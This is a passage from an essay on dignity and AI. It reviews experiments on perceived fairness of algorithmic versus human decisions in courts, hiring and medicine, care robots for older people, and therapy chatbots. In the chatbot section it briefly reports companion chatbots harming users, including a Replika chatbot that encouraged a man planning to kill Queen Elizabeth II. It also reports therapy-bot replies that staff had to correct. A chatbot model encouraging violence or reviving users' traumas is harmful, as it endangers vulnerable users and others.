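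Participants' written comments suggest that the difference between human and machine decisions was less sharp than the averages imply. One felt respected by the app because it "asked me appropriate questions about my symptoms". Another, refused by a human, complained of being "treated as a number in an equation". People felt less respected in the ventilator stories in general, perhaps because allocating a ventilator means ranking patients, whether a person or a machine does it.

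Formosa and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the app or the professional was, and say they don't know which one participants thought was better. Some of the 0.41 gap may therefore reflect worry about a missed cancer. Ruling that out would require a comparison matched for accuracy.

### John Smith before a robot judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent, so assumed differences in competence are less likely to explain its results. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who always loses his case. A human or an algorithm denies him a refund for a $2,500 camera, denies him bail on a drug charge, or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that John had a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed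 his words. Some read that anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. All participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.31. The gap was not significantly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. This is evidence against the idea that people mainly want a human judge when blame is at stake, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

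A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 between the fairness ratings of human and algorithmic judges. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 and understandable reasoning by 0.30, so together they added about as much as having a human judge. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both no less fair than a human who offered neither. But the two features helped human judges at least as much, so a human who offered both was still rated fairer. The result is most useful for comparing software with rushed hearings in which the judge neither listens nor explains.

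The researchers also examined why people thought the algorithm less fair. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap in perceived fairness and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the decision-maker had understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that John had been able to voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates rely on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly. Still, they suggest that many participants thought the algorithm less accurate, even though the researchers had matched the outcomes and the story praised both decision-makers.

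Much of the gap therefore seems to come from distrust, but the thoroughness ratings are ambiguous. Participants rated whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts about John, and someone who believes in recognition respect could say that John is owed this, as well as that it helps avoid mistakes. The four shares add up to about 70%, which leaves very roughly 0.17 points of the gap for everything else, including any sense that only a person should judge another person.

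### Courts and hiring in 2026

People in the newest experiments still prefer human decisions to fully automated ones, but in courts most of that preference disappears once a human has the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two more experiments with 7,651 participants, who again rated algorithms as less fair than human judges. The gap vanished when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern among 264 people, who rated a legal decision as less fair, including on interactional justice, when the researchers attributed it to an AI, but rated human–AI teams much like humans.

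The gap also varied with participants' race and politics. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of an earlier presentation of the larger study, reports a much smaller gap among Black participants than among white ones. In the published version, human review removed the gap for white and conservative participants but only reduced it for Black liberals. Perhaps people who expect less from human judges lose less when software replaces those judges, and are less reassured by a judge's signature.

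*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent check for bias. Human involvement made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which would spare 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, had about the same effect (28.5 points).

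An appeal added about 16 points, an explanation and a human evaluation from the start about 13 each, and a bias check 7. The value of an appeal barely changed between error rates of 10% and 30%, though people who wanted one only to correct mistakes should have wanted it more when the system made more of them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting people challenge a decision. It may correct errors, or it may respect their dignity whether or not the result changes. The job seekers' answers fit the second reason better than a simple version of the first. But Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made many mistakes.

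Another result counts against the idea that the job seekers wanted individual attention. In some of the systems, the AI screened applicants first and a human then chose among those who passed. An applicant whom the AI screens out gets no more human attention than under a fully automatic system. Yet people valued this arrangement nearly as much (26 points) as one in which the AI only made suggestions and a human decided about everyone (29 points).

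### Doctors, patients and AI

The medical findings are less consistent. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) had 249 participants evaluate a consultation with an AI, a human physician, or an AI with human involvement. They trusted the human physician's diagnosis most, and human involvement did not raise trust in the AI to the same level. But their ratings of the relationship and of their emotions did not differ significantly between the three. Explaining the diagnosis improved every rating in all three cases. If that pattern is typical, patients doubt an AI's competence more than the way it treats them. But with only 249 participants and many conditions, the study could easily have missed a small difference in how respected people felt.

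People also think less of doctors who use AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment that showed 1,276 adults a physician and varied whether, and for what, the physician used AI. Participants rated the physician's empathy 4.00 when AI was not mentioned and 3.80 when it only did administrative work. The drop is small, but it does not fit the court experiments, in which people accepted an AI's help as long as a human decided. It seems unlikely that software that does a doctor's paperwork treats a patient as an object. The lower ratings probably reflect what people infer about the doctor, for instance that she is less capable or less interested.

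Real patients express worries like those in the vignettes. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), 26 of 36 patients were concerned that AI could not provide empathy and individual care. A 57-year-old man feared a future of token human approval, in which "the doctor no longer thinks" and only carries out what the AI says. The patients were mostly asking for doctors to keep the final decision, not for hospitals to do without AI.

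It is hard to say whether the preference for humans has shrunk since 2022, because the researchers used different stories and scales. The experiments also tested people's idea of an AI, so newer models have had little chance to change the results. Wang and colleagues described each hiring system in six short lines, and Demir and colleagues varied only whom they named as the decision-maker. Someone who spends an hour explaining her situation to a current model and receives an answer to each point might feel more respected than the participants did, or might feel worse on learning that no person would read any of it.

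### When people prefer the machine

The preference for a human decision-maker sometimes reverses. *For Me or Against Me?* describes six experiments in which people thought an AI fairer than a human when the decision went against them, because they saw the AI as unemotional. This advantage shrank when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), people chose whether a human or an AI would interview them. More than twice as many chose the AI when they faced an unfavourable evaluation from a human as when they faced a favourable one.

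These results support Huq's guess about the welfare applicant. They conflict with the robot-court experiments, in which John always lost and people still preferred the human, and with the medical vignettes, in which a refusal from the AI never felt more respectful than one from a human. The difference may depend on which human people imagine. A manager's rejection can look like personal dislike, but few patients suspect that a doctor would deny them a kidney for that reason.

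In an interview with Molloy (2022), *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?*, Formosa suggested that patients who fear being judged by a doctor, for example over an illness caused by smoking, might be more comfortable with an AI. The 2025 experiment on consultations varied how much stigma the illness carried and found no such preference. The idea may still hold for people who have felt a doctor's contempt, which a short story can hardly reproduce.

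### Whether the questions measure dignity

The wording of the questions makes it hard to separate dignity from related ideas. Formosa and colleagues averaged the question about dignity with three others, so they have no separate score for it. The resulting scale of how respected people felt correlated more strongly with trust in the decision-maker (0.66) and satisfaction with the outcome (0.64) than with dehumanisation, the feeling of being treated as an object (−0.45). A perfect correlation would be 1 or −1.

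The dehumanisation scale looks more promising because scores varied with who decided, even when people got what they wanted. But some participants may have agreed that an app treated them like an object simply because an app is a machine. One wrote that a "machine will treat anybody as a machine". Others answered that the question didn't apply, since an AI has no feelings and so neither respects nor disrespects anyone.

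Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about fairness but not dignity, so they can say only how much of the perceived unfairness came from other beliefs. Wang and colleagues stated the error rates, which deals with accuracy better than praising both decision-makers does. Even so, they conclude that concern for one's standing, concern for dignity, and distrust of unaccountable systems would each produce the pattern they observed.

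A better experiment would change one thing at a time to test whether people feel disrespected by an AI's decision because nobody considered their case or because nobody is accountable for it. Researchers could put real applicants through a real process and show them evidence that the software and the staff made the same mistakes. One group would have a named official who answers for the software, another a reviewer who reads every word, and a third a reviewer who signs without reading. If only the careful reviewer removed the feeling of disrespect, applicants would seem to want someone to consider them. If the named official removed it equally well, accountability would be the better explanation.

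### Feeling respected and being respected

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only social dignity, not whether anyone had denied the applicants the recognition respect they are owed. People can feel insulted by something harmless. The interviewee who found an exact cut-off "mean" may be an example, since an exact rule can protect applicants from a clerk's whims. Similarly, in the medical vignettes, patients who were refused a kidney or ventilator felt less respected than patients who received one, even though the same decision-maker used the same data. Being refused a kidney is terrible, and on Nussbaum's account, whether a person can get one matters greatly to her dignity, but a refusal does not mean that the decision-maker held her in contempt.

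People can also be satisfied with treatment that would be wrong under most accounts of dignity. The clearest case is the 2026 court experiments, in which a brief human review reassured people as much as a thorough one. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an organisation uses nominal oversight to make a flawed system look legitimate. Uber told drivers that people had reviewed their cases, and if the judges in Amsterdam had relied on how reassuring that sounded, the drivers would have lost. In the participants' defence, even a brief review leaves a judge responsible for the result, which is worth something, but this defence doesn't apply when the judge never opens the file.

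Henning and Langenbach (2024) found in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* that giving individual reasons improved people's view of automated government decisions more than their view of human ones, and largely closed the gap between them. But as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, an explanation can sound right without reflecting how the system reached its result. An applicant who receives a convincing but false explanation may feel fully respected, but on the Kantian account she is worse off than someone who receives no explanation, because the agency has deceived her.

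The ratings still matter because feeling humiliated is itself a harm, which counts under the welfare framing. They may also be evidence about expressive wrongs, because what an act conveys depends partly on how people generally understand it. For example, refusing to shake someone's hand is an insult only where people shake hands. If most applicants take an automatic rejection to mean they are not worth anyone's time, an employer who knows this and still rejects people automatically conveys something close to that.

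On this view, the insult could fade as people get used to automatic decisions, just as customers stopped expecting a bank clerk to hand them their cash. It would fade less if people were reacting to the reasons for using AI. Several interviewees for *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care* (2026) blamed the dehumanising effects of AI in health care on the drive to cut costs. Patients may feel more respected by a hospital that uses AI to give them more time with their doctors than by one that uses it to reduce that time.

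## Robots in the care of older people

Caring for a frail person, unlike deciding on a loan or recommending a sentence, consists largely of touching her. Someone has to lift her out of bed, wash her and help her to the toilet. In most of the experiments on AI decisions, people preferred a human to a machine, but that preference may not hold for intimate care, because many people feel humiliated when another person has to undress or clean them.

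### What care robots do

Most care robots do one job. The Japanese robot RIBA, which has the face of a teddy bear, can carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. My Spoon, also Japanese, lets people who cannot control their hands feed themselves, and Panasonic has built a hair-washing robot with 24 fingers. Monitoring robots detect falls, remind people to take their medicine and let relatives look in by video. Other robots provide company. The best known is Paro, a furry robotic baby seal that weighs about as much as a human baby and blinks, moves and makes seal noises when someone strokes it.

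Chen (2026), in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern*, an article for a Chinese state news site, describes a care home in Wuzhen where one robot delivers meals and another demonstrates gymnastics for residents to copy. With a mobile shower system, one carer can bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. The home's director says her staff can spend the time they save talking to residents. China had about 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025 and may be short of more than five million care workers within five years.

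Social robots named Emma and Willi look after older people in Germany, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026). A machine that could do everything a carer does is much further off. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one household that already relies on a robot, but calls the quest for helpful, lifelike home robots "still mostly a pipe dream".

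### The capabilities account applied to robots

Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) opens with an old woman who has had no visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her a tray of food, tries to chat about the weather, encourages her to eat up, and then leaves. "At least you give my life some meaning," she tells the robot seal in her lap. The woman has food, safety and something to stroke, yet most readers will think her life has gone badly wrong. Sharkey uses Nussbaum's list of capabilities to explain what such a life lacks and what robots could add to it.

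Robots probably help most with movement. Bodily integrity includes being able to move freely from place to place, and an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, can restore some of that freedom to a frail man. This makes it easier for him to exercise other capabilities, such as affiliation, by visiting friends, and senses, imagination and thought, by going to a concert or a church service. A monitoring robot can protect his bodily health by calling for help after a fall, though an exoskeleton he cannot use safely may cause a fall.

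In *Sociable Robots for Later Life* (2021), the philosopher Nancy Jecker uses the same approach to argue for care robots. She thinks they could also support the capability for life, which she understands as having an unfinished story rather than reaching a certain age. A machine that helps a man wash and dress lets him go out and add to his story, and it gives him more control over his surroundings than he has while he waits for his daughter to finish work. Robots can also give people control over their meals. *Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) quotes a 75-year-old who might prefer a feeding robot to a nurse because he or she would control when the spoon came.

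Sharkey suggests that Paro, a robot seal, can help with emotions and play by calming people with dementia and giving residents and staff something to enjoy together. She does not link any robot to relations with other species, and Paro presumably doesn't count as another species. Mihailov and Wangmo retell how a medical director brought plants, birds and dogs into a nursing home instead, and how a nurse phoned him at three one morning to ask whether he was coming to clean up after a dog.

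The main danger is to affiliation. When a machine takes over lifting or washing, an older person loses contact with a carer, and relatives who can check in by video may visit less often. Affiliation also includes self-respect, which a robot threatens if it moves someone without asking, as if she were an object, as does a camera that follows her all day.

Human carers can also treat residents as objects, as Sharkey acknowledges. In 2012 the BBC broadcast hidden-camera footage of carers slapping a woman with Alzheimer's disease, pulling her about and washing her without speaking to her.

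Some robots raise one capability and lower another. A robot that stops a woman with mild dementia from leaving the house at night restricts her movement but may keep her out of a care home. Nussbaum's rule that one capability cannot make up for another does not settle the choice, because the woman loses something either way. Sharkey notes that Nussbaum later softened the rule for tragic choices, using an idea from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. Some capabilities, such as affiliation, are "fertile" because they open up others, and some losses, such as constant humiliation, are "corrosive" because they damage the rest of a life. This probably favours the robot if friends still visit the woman at home, and the care home if nobody does.

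Sharkey also notes that the list omits privacy, which older people often raise, and does not distinguish real company from simulated company. But one advantage of the list is that it does not rely on residents saying they are satisfied, since people in restricted circumstances learn to want less. A resident who says the seal is company enough may mean it but may also have stopped expecting visitors. Judging by welfare misses this if welfare is measured only by satisfaction.

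### Patients who can no longer act

The capabilities account's list of things people can do and be is hard to apply to patients who can do almost nothing. Wolfsteller (2023) objects that the account conflicts with German law on patients in a persistent vegetative state and, because it defines human beings by their abilities and active striving, risks excluding most people who need care from human dignity. In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum suggested that a permanent vegetative state is no longer a human form of life. The German constitutional judges, by contrast, wrote in their 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft that everyone has dignity whatever their physical or mental condition.

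Wolfsteller is right about people in a vegetative state but overstates the problem for everyone else. Nussbaum requires only minimal agency, which a man with advanced dementia shows when he turns his head away from a spoon.

The objection matters because some people would give robots first to the patients who seem least able to mind. In interviews for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, some members of the public accepted a robot assistant only for patients who were unconscious or had no family or friends. On the capabilities account, it is hard to say what an unconscious patient would lose. German law gives her dignity the same weight as anyone's, but that does not rule out the machine either. Hospitals already use mattresses that shift a patient's weight automatically, and few people object. She would more likely be wronged if the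 staff, once they had the machine, stopped doing things like addressing her by name or noticing that her gown had come open.

### Washing, toilets and social dignity

Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, propose judging care robots by social dignity. They divide it into the self-respect that people keep by doing certain things alone and the respect that others show them. Most adults wash and use the toilet in private, so a helper in the room damages their self-respect, but a robot is more like a tool. Felber and colleagues would still leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to people, because these are social occasions. They think robots would also spare carers some embarrassment, and some sexual harassment from the people they wash.

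Interviews provide some support for using robots in intimate care. Mihailov and Wangmo drew on conversations with 67 people in Switzerland: 27 people aged 65 or over, 23 professional carers and 17 people who cared for relatives. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than let so many different carers see her in that state. A relative said that having a young male apprentice shower their mother-in-law was "not an option". But many interviewees also found Pepper, the humanoid robot under discussion, cold, and did not want it to replace people. According to *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, which comes from the same project, people were more willing to accept a robot if human carers were unavailable, and older interviewees were also more willing if human carers were unpleasant.

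Surveys and interviews elsewhere are less favourable to robots. UPI (2012) reports an American study in which people aged 65 to 93 considered 48 household tasks. They generally preferred a robot for laundry and cleaning, but tended to prefer a human for dressing, eating and bathing. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, the interviewees opposed robots for every care task, and most saw them as a violation of family values. In a reader poll in Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants*, however, almost half of the respondents wanted a bathing robot to work without supervision, though readers of a robotics website are hardly typical.

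The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023). It asked 1,273 Americans to imagine living in a nursing home. About half read that a human looked after them, and the rest read that a robot did. All of them rated how comfortable they would feel in two situations, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Human carer | Robot carer | Difference |
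|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a drink | 4.84 | 4.06 | 0.78 |
| Help with personal hygiene | 3.93 | 3.37 | 0.56 |

People preferred the human to the robot in both situations, but the gap was smaller for hygiene, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among the 114 participants who said they already needed nursing care, ratings for the human and the robot did not differ significantly. That group is too small for firm conclusions, and about three-quarters of them were men. Still, people who need care seem to mind the robot less than people who only imagine needing it. The evidence supports offering a machine for intimate care, but does not show that most people would choose one.

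Felber and colleagues claim that social dignity gives clearer guidance than welfare. They imagine a nursing home that keeps very old residents blissful with heroin, which they say would be acceptable by the standard of welfare but not of dignity. But social dignity, as they define it, depends on how people perceive their own dignity, and a blissful resident perceives no insult. The example needs a kind of dignity that others can violate without the person feeling it. Their best case, the closed bathroom door, can be explained without dignity, because embarrassment is a harm to welfare and people can choose whom they want in the room.

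Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) argue for a more demanding standard in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*: respecting someone's dignity means meeting her needs, supporting her in acting for herself, and engaging with her as someone who thinks and feels. Robots have no duties, but people ought to build them to serve these aims, just as clockmakers ought to make clocks that keep time. Laitinen and colleagues also distinguish violating dignity, for example by injuring someone, from neglecting it. A robot might keep a man clean and fed without violating his dignity, but if he gets no other care, they would call this neglect, because nobody engages with him. They accept that this lack of engagement matters less for someone with plenty of company outside care.

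This standard explains why the same robot can be acceptable for one person and not for another. In most cases it also reduces to a concern for welfare, since loneliness is bad for people and the remedy is company.

### Robot seals, robot dogs and pretence

Paro, a robotic seal, has a better record than critics might expect. Sharkey describes a woman with dementia who had not spoken for over a year until she pulled the seal towards her and began to talk about the farm where she grew up. Afterwards she still spoke a little with staff and family. Laitinen and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found social robots seemed to reduce agitation and anxiety, but warn that high-quality studies are rare.

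The Australian nursing researcher Wendy Moyle led one of the larger trials, published in 2017, which involved 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. For ten weeks, some had regular sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and others received their usual care. Paro held people's attention better than the switched-off seal. On video, the people with Paro showed somewhat more pleasure and less agitation than those who had no seal, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ. The benefits were modest, and part of them may come from having something soft to hold.

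Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that attachment to a robot always involves deception. But there is no deception when a resident strokes Paro, a robot seal, knowing what it is, just as there is none when someone cries at a film. Some people with dementia do believe that the seal is alive. This looks worrying on the Kantian account because they cannot agree to a pretence they do not understand. Much depends on what the staff do. A carer who says "this is a robot seal" and lets the resident treat it as she likes is not lying to her, but one who tells her the seal will miss her comes close to lying.

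Some older people also find these machines insulting. Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues, in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, showed 16 Australians aged 65 or over who lived alone short videos of a talking assistant, a small toy-like vehicle and a furry robot dog. One woman called the vehicle "a kids' toy" and found it patronising. Another feared that a visitor who caught her talking to a robot would decide it was "time for her to move on", and that she would lose her independence. Many liked the dog, which some called beautiful or compassionate. One woman found it repellent because she would have to pretend to be happy with it, and she disliked pretending with people too.

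The people interviewed could look after themselves, and the videos showed the robots in a flattering light, so the interviews are not evidence of how nursing home residents feel. They do show that the insult comes partly from what others assume about old people. A home that gives a robot seal to every resident over 80 treats them all as children, but it makes no such assumption when it gives one to a resident who asks for it.

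### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

The most common fear is that managers will use robots to employ fewer carers, and the best evidence on this comes from Japan. For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed Japanese nursing homes over several years. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, and their carers shifted effort towards "human touch" tasks. These homes also physically restrained residents less often, and fewer residents developed bedsores.

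ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by an American technology think tank, links robot adoption to 26% fewer pressure ulcers, 7% fewer night-time falls and 3% fewer full-time care workers, although total employment grew. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) find that robots made it easier to retain staff and increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts. Residents may therefore see more carers, but fewer who are there every day and know them well. One man with dementia in Britain had 106 different carers in the last year of his life, which his wife described as a violation of his dignity.

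However, homes with mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls, Lee and colleagues report elsewhere. The finding fits Sharkey's warning about exoskeletons, though more falls may mean that people who used to stay in bed are now walking. Well-run homes may also be more likely to buy robots, which would make the robots look better than they are.

How a manager uses the time saved matters more than the machine. If a home gives each of its 40 residents two half-hour baths a week, with two carers at each bath, bathing takes 80 hours of staff time a week. A shower system like the one in Wuzhen would cut that to 40. The 40 hours saved could give every resident an extra hour of company a week. They are also roughly one full-time job, and if the manager cuts that job to save money, residents get no extra company and have one carer instead of two at bath time.

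### A resident who needs help at night

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has had a stroke. She thinks clearly but cannot get out of bed alone, and she needs the toilet twice a night. Her nursing home has a machine that lifts her, takes her to the toilet, washes her and puts her back to bed. She starts and stops it with a button, and it is as safe as a trained carer. No such machine was available when Felber and colleagues wrote, although companies in Japan and South Korea sell devices that collect waste and wash a person in bed. Whether the home should use the machine depends on what would happen without it.

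The first possibility is an attentive carer who comes within five minutes, knocks and knows how the woman likes to be lifted. The machine would give her more privacy, but she would lose two short conversations a night. Some people would be glad of the privacy, and others, especially those with few visitors, would miss the company. Since there are reasons of dignity on both sides, the woman can decide for herself, and there is no reason to override her choice.

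A second possibility is an overstretched carer. On a ten-hour shift she is responsible for 24 people who each need two 15-minute visits, a total of 12 hours of work. She arrives late, pulls the woman up without a word and hurries off, and some residents wet their beds while they wait. Mihailov and Wangmo quote a 92-year-old in a similar position who said, "Now they took my dignity, I have to wait to get my diapers changed." Here the machine does better on welfare, on choice and on every account of dignity except perhaps one that requires a human being whatever the consequences.

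If 16 of the 24 residents choose the machine, the carer's work falls from 12 hours to four. She can then be patient with the eight who want her and sit with anyone who cannot sleep. But if the manager also puts her in charge of a second floor with the same needs, her work doubles to eight hours and she has little time to sit with anyone.

The third possibility is no carer at all. This happened to Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina in London who had suffered a stroke and needed help to get to the toilet at night. Her council withdrew the money for a night carer and offered her incontinence pads, although she was not incontinent. Sharkey quotes her saying that, for her, living with dignity meant knowing she had "the help I need to go to the toilet". In 2011 the UK's Supreme Court ruled against her. A machine that helped her to the toilet would have been better than pads, because she could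 have used the toilet at night as she did during the day.

However, almost any machine can be justified if the alternative is no care, and McDonald had no carer because the council wanted to save about £22,000 a year. If good machines existed, a council might claim that it owed people like her nothing more than a machine, while richer people went on paying for carers. On the status account, people like her could complain that they were being denied equal standing. The complaint would be weak if most people preferred the machine, and strong if only those who could not pay for a carer had to use it.

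McDonald's case also shows what dignity can add for someone who is able to choose. The pads would have kept her dry and safe. Her humiliation counts under the welfare framing, but a council could decide that £22,000 does more good elsewhere. Her choice does not settle the matter either, since councils cannot pay for everything people prefer. She needed an argument that some kinds of help come before savings of this sort. A threshold like Nussbaum's supplies one, though it does not require the help to come from a human.

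Suppose the woman has advanced dementia and no longer understands what the machine is. Felber and colleagues think the autonomy framing fails here because she cannot consent, but it fails only partly, since her family may know what she wanted earlier. If she always dreaded strangers washing her, that is a reason to use the machine. If she screams when its arms slide under her, that is a stronger reason to stop, and the welfare framing already covers it.

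The difficult case is a resident who left no wishes and stays calm whatever happens. Staff in some homes leave people with dementia on the toilet with the door open while they do other jobs. Most people would say that staff should close the door because this resident is a person, even if she doesn't notice, just as they would say that the orderlies wronged the unconscious patient they photographed. That reason is one of dignity, and a machine that always closed the door would treat her better in this respect than an overstretched carer who leaves it open.

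A home might also calm her by having the machine imitate her daughter's voice. Many people would feel that this wrongs her, even if she slept better. Yet kind carers sometimes answer when a confused resident calls them by her daughter's name, and few people blame them. A carer can stop if the pretence upsets the resident, and someone would have to watch for that if the machine did the pretending. Dignity may require such attention when she cannot ask for it, but it does not clearly require a human to do the washing.

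A resident with severe dementia might lose something if a machine washed her. Laitinen and colleagues note that touch may be the most effective way for people in her condition to communicate. If washing is the only time anyone touches her, a home that gives the job to a machine should make sure somebody holds her hand at another time of day.

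## Chatbots as therapists and companions

The best argument for machines in nursing homes is that they can leave carers more time to talk to residents, but chatbots take over the talking itself. People who use chatbots for therapy or company have usually chosen to, can stop at any time and often feel better afterwards, so this use may be acceptable under both the welfare and autonomy framings. Anyone who still thinks it is wrong needs another reason, and two recent arguments are based on dignity.

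### Whether the chatbots help

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers had trained on model therapy conversations. Of 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, 106 got the chatbot at once and 104 had to wait eight weeks. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). About two-fifths of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average drop of 51% in symptoms of depression, but that figure does not allow for people who would have recovered without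 help.

Users spent about six hours with Therabot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy, which is a closer comparison to a therapist than a waiting list is. For 12 weeks in 2025, a third of 995 distressed university students in Israel used Kai, a third attended group therapy and a third were on a waiting list. Kai's users ended with anxiety scores 2.17 points lower, on a 21-point scale, than the students in group therapy. But Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and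 depression*, reports that group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so Kai outperformed a treatment that was not working. On depression, Kai did better than the waiting list but not group therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The lead researcher is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depression on one of two scales over three weeks, and the app did no better than ChatGPT. The trial had only 147 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten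 trials and found a moderate benefit for depression and none for anxiety, though eight of the ten used older programs that choose from prepared replies.

Evidence of harm comes mostly from companion apps. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) collect reports about Replika, whose users can choose a chatbot as a friend, girlfriend or mentor. Some users said that the chatbot had revived past traumas. Others put its supposed needs before their own, and some grieved in 2023 when the company removed its erotic features. A British court heard that a Replika chatbot had encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Such reports cannot show how common the harm is. The trials cannot rule it out either, since they mostly tested supervised products for a few weeks. But some people seem to get better with a chatbot, and the arguments from dignity need to be tested against their cases.

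### Automated therapy and three strands of dignity

*Is Automated Therapy Dignified?* (Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, 2026) examines how dignity can be damaged rather than defining it. It uses the philosopher Suzy Killmister's account, which has three strands. Personal dignity means living up to one's own standards. Social dignity means living up to a community's standards, which usually earns the community's respect. Status dignity is the treatment that a community's standards require for members of a category, such as patients or human beings.

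They discuss therapy that normally involves a patient and medical staff and uses neither drugs nor surgery. They call it automated when AI replaces the staff wholly or partly, works alongside them, or makes a new form of therapy possible. They consider how automated therapy affects privacy, access and human contact, but not whether it works, which is a question for trials.

Someone who finds it demeaning to confess her troubles to a stranger can keep to her own standards by telling a machine instead. She loses this advantage if the information gets out, and one study found that 44% of 578 mental health apps shared personal health information with third parties. A leak may shame her in front of her community, and it breaks the confidentiality she is owed as a patient.

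Access to care matters because illness can stop people from living up to any of these standards. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren call long waiting times disrespectful. But a chatbot that is always available may be bad for a patient who needs to learn boundaries, and if it closed at midnight, she would probably switch to one that stayed open.

On human contact, they think that current AI cannot empathise and that offering it to someone in desperate need may be disrespectful. They conclude that replacing therapists with AI may harm patients' dignity, but that adding AI to human care need not. However, they also imagine a therapist who makes fun of his clients after work. He treats them with contempt, while a program only fails to show them respect, so AI has to be compared with therapists as they actually are. Overall, they think automated therapy could support all three strands of dignity or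 damage them, depending on the patient and the safeguards.

Much of this analysis could do without the word "dignity". The harm of a leak is a loss of privacy, and if treatment restores a patient's dignity by making her well, it is already good on welfare grounds. Only status dignity might identify a further wrong. Yet on Killmister's account, what patients are owed depends on their community's standards, so the wrong would disappear if the community came to regard chatbots as normal treatment. It is also hard to see who has disrespected a patient who knew what the chatbot was, could have had a therapist and preferred the chatbot. An objection to her choice would have to be about what she owes herself.

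### Duties to oneself

Kant thought people have such duties. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he condemned servility and wrote that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when others step on him. He also objected to kneeling before images of the divine, because the worshipper humbles himself before an idol of his own making. A Replika companion might be compared to such an idol, since users choose its name, looks and personality.

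The American philosopher Thomas Hill gave a modern example in 1973. A wife defers to her husband in everything, from her clothes to where they live, because she believes that serving him is her proper role. She is content and nobody forces her. Hill thought she still lacked self-respect because she did not understand or value her equal moral standing. If he is right, a person can fall short of what her dignity requires even when her welfare and choices look satisfactory.

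Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that duties to oneself make no sense. Someone who is owed a duty can release the other person from it, so anyone could release herself from a duty to herself whenever she liked, and such a duty would not bind her. Kantians reply that some claims cannot be waived, just as nobody can sell himself into slavery. Those who reject duties to oneself can still say that the wife has reason to think better of herself, which may be all a critic of chatbots needs.

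### The mimicry argument

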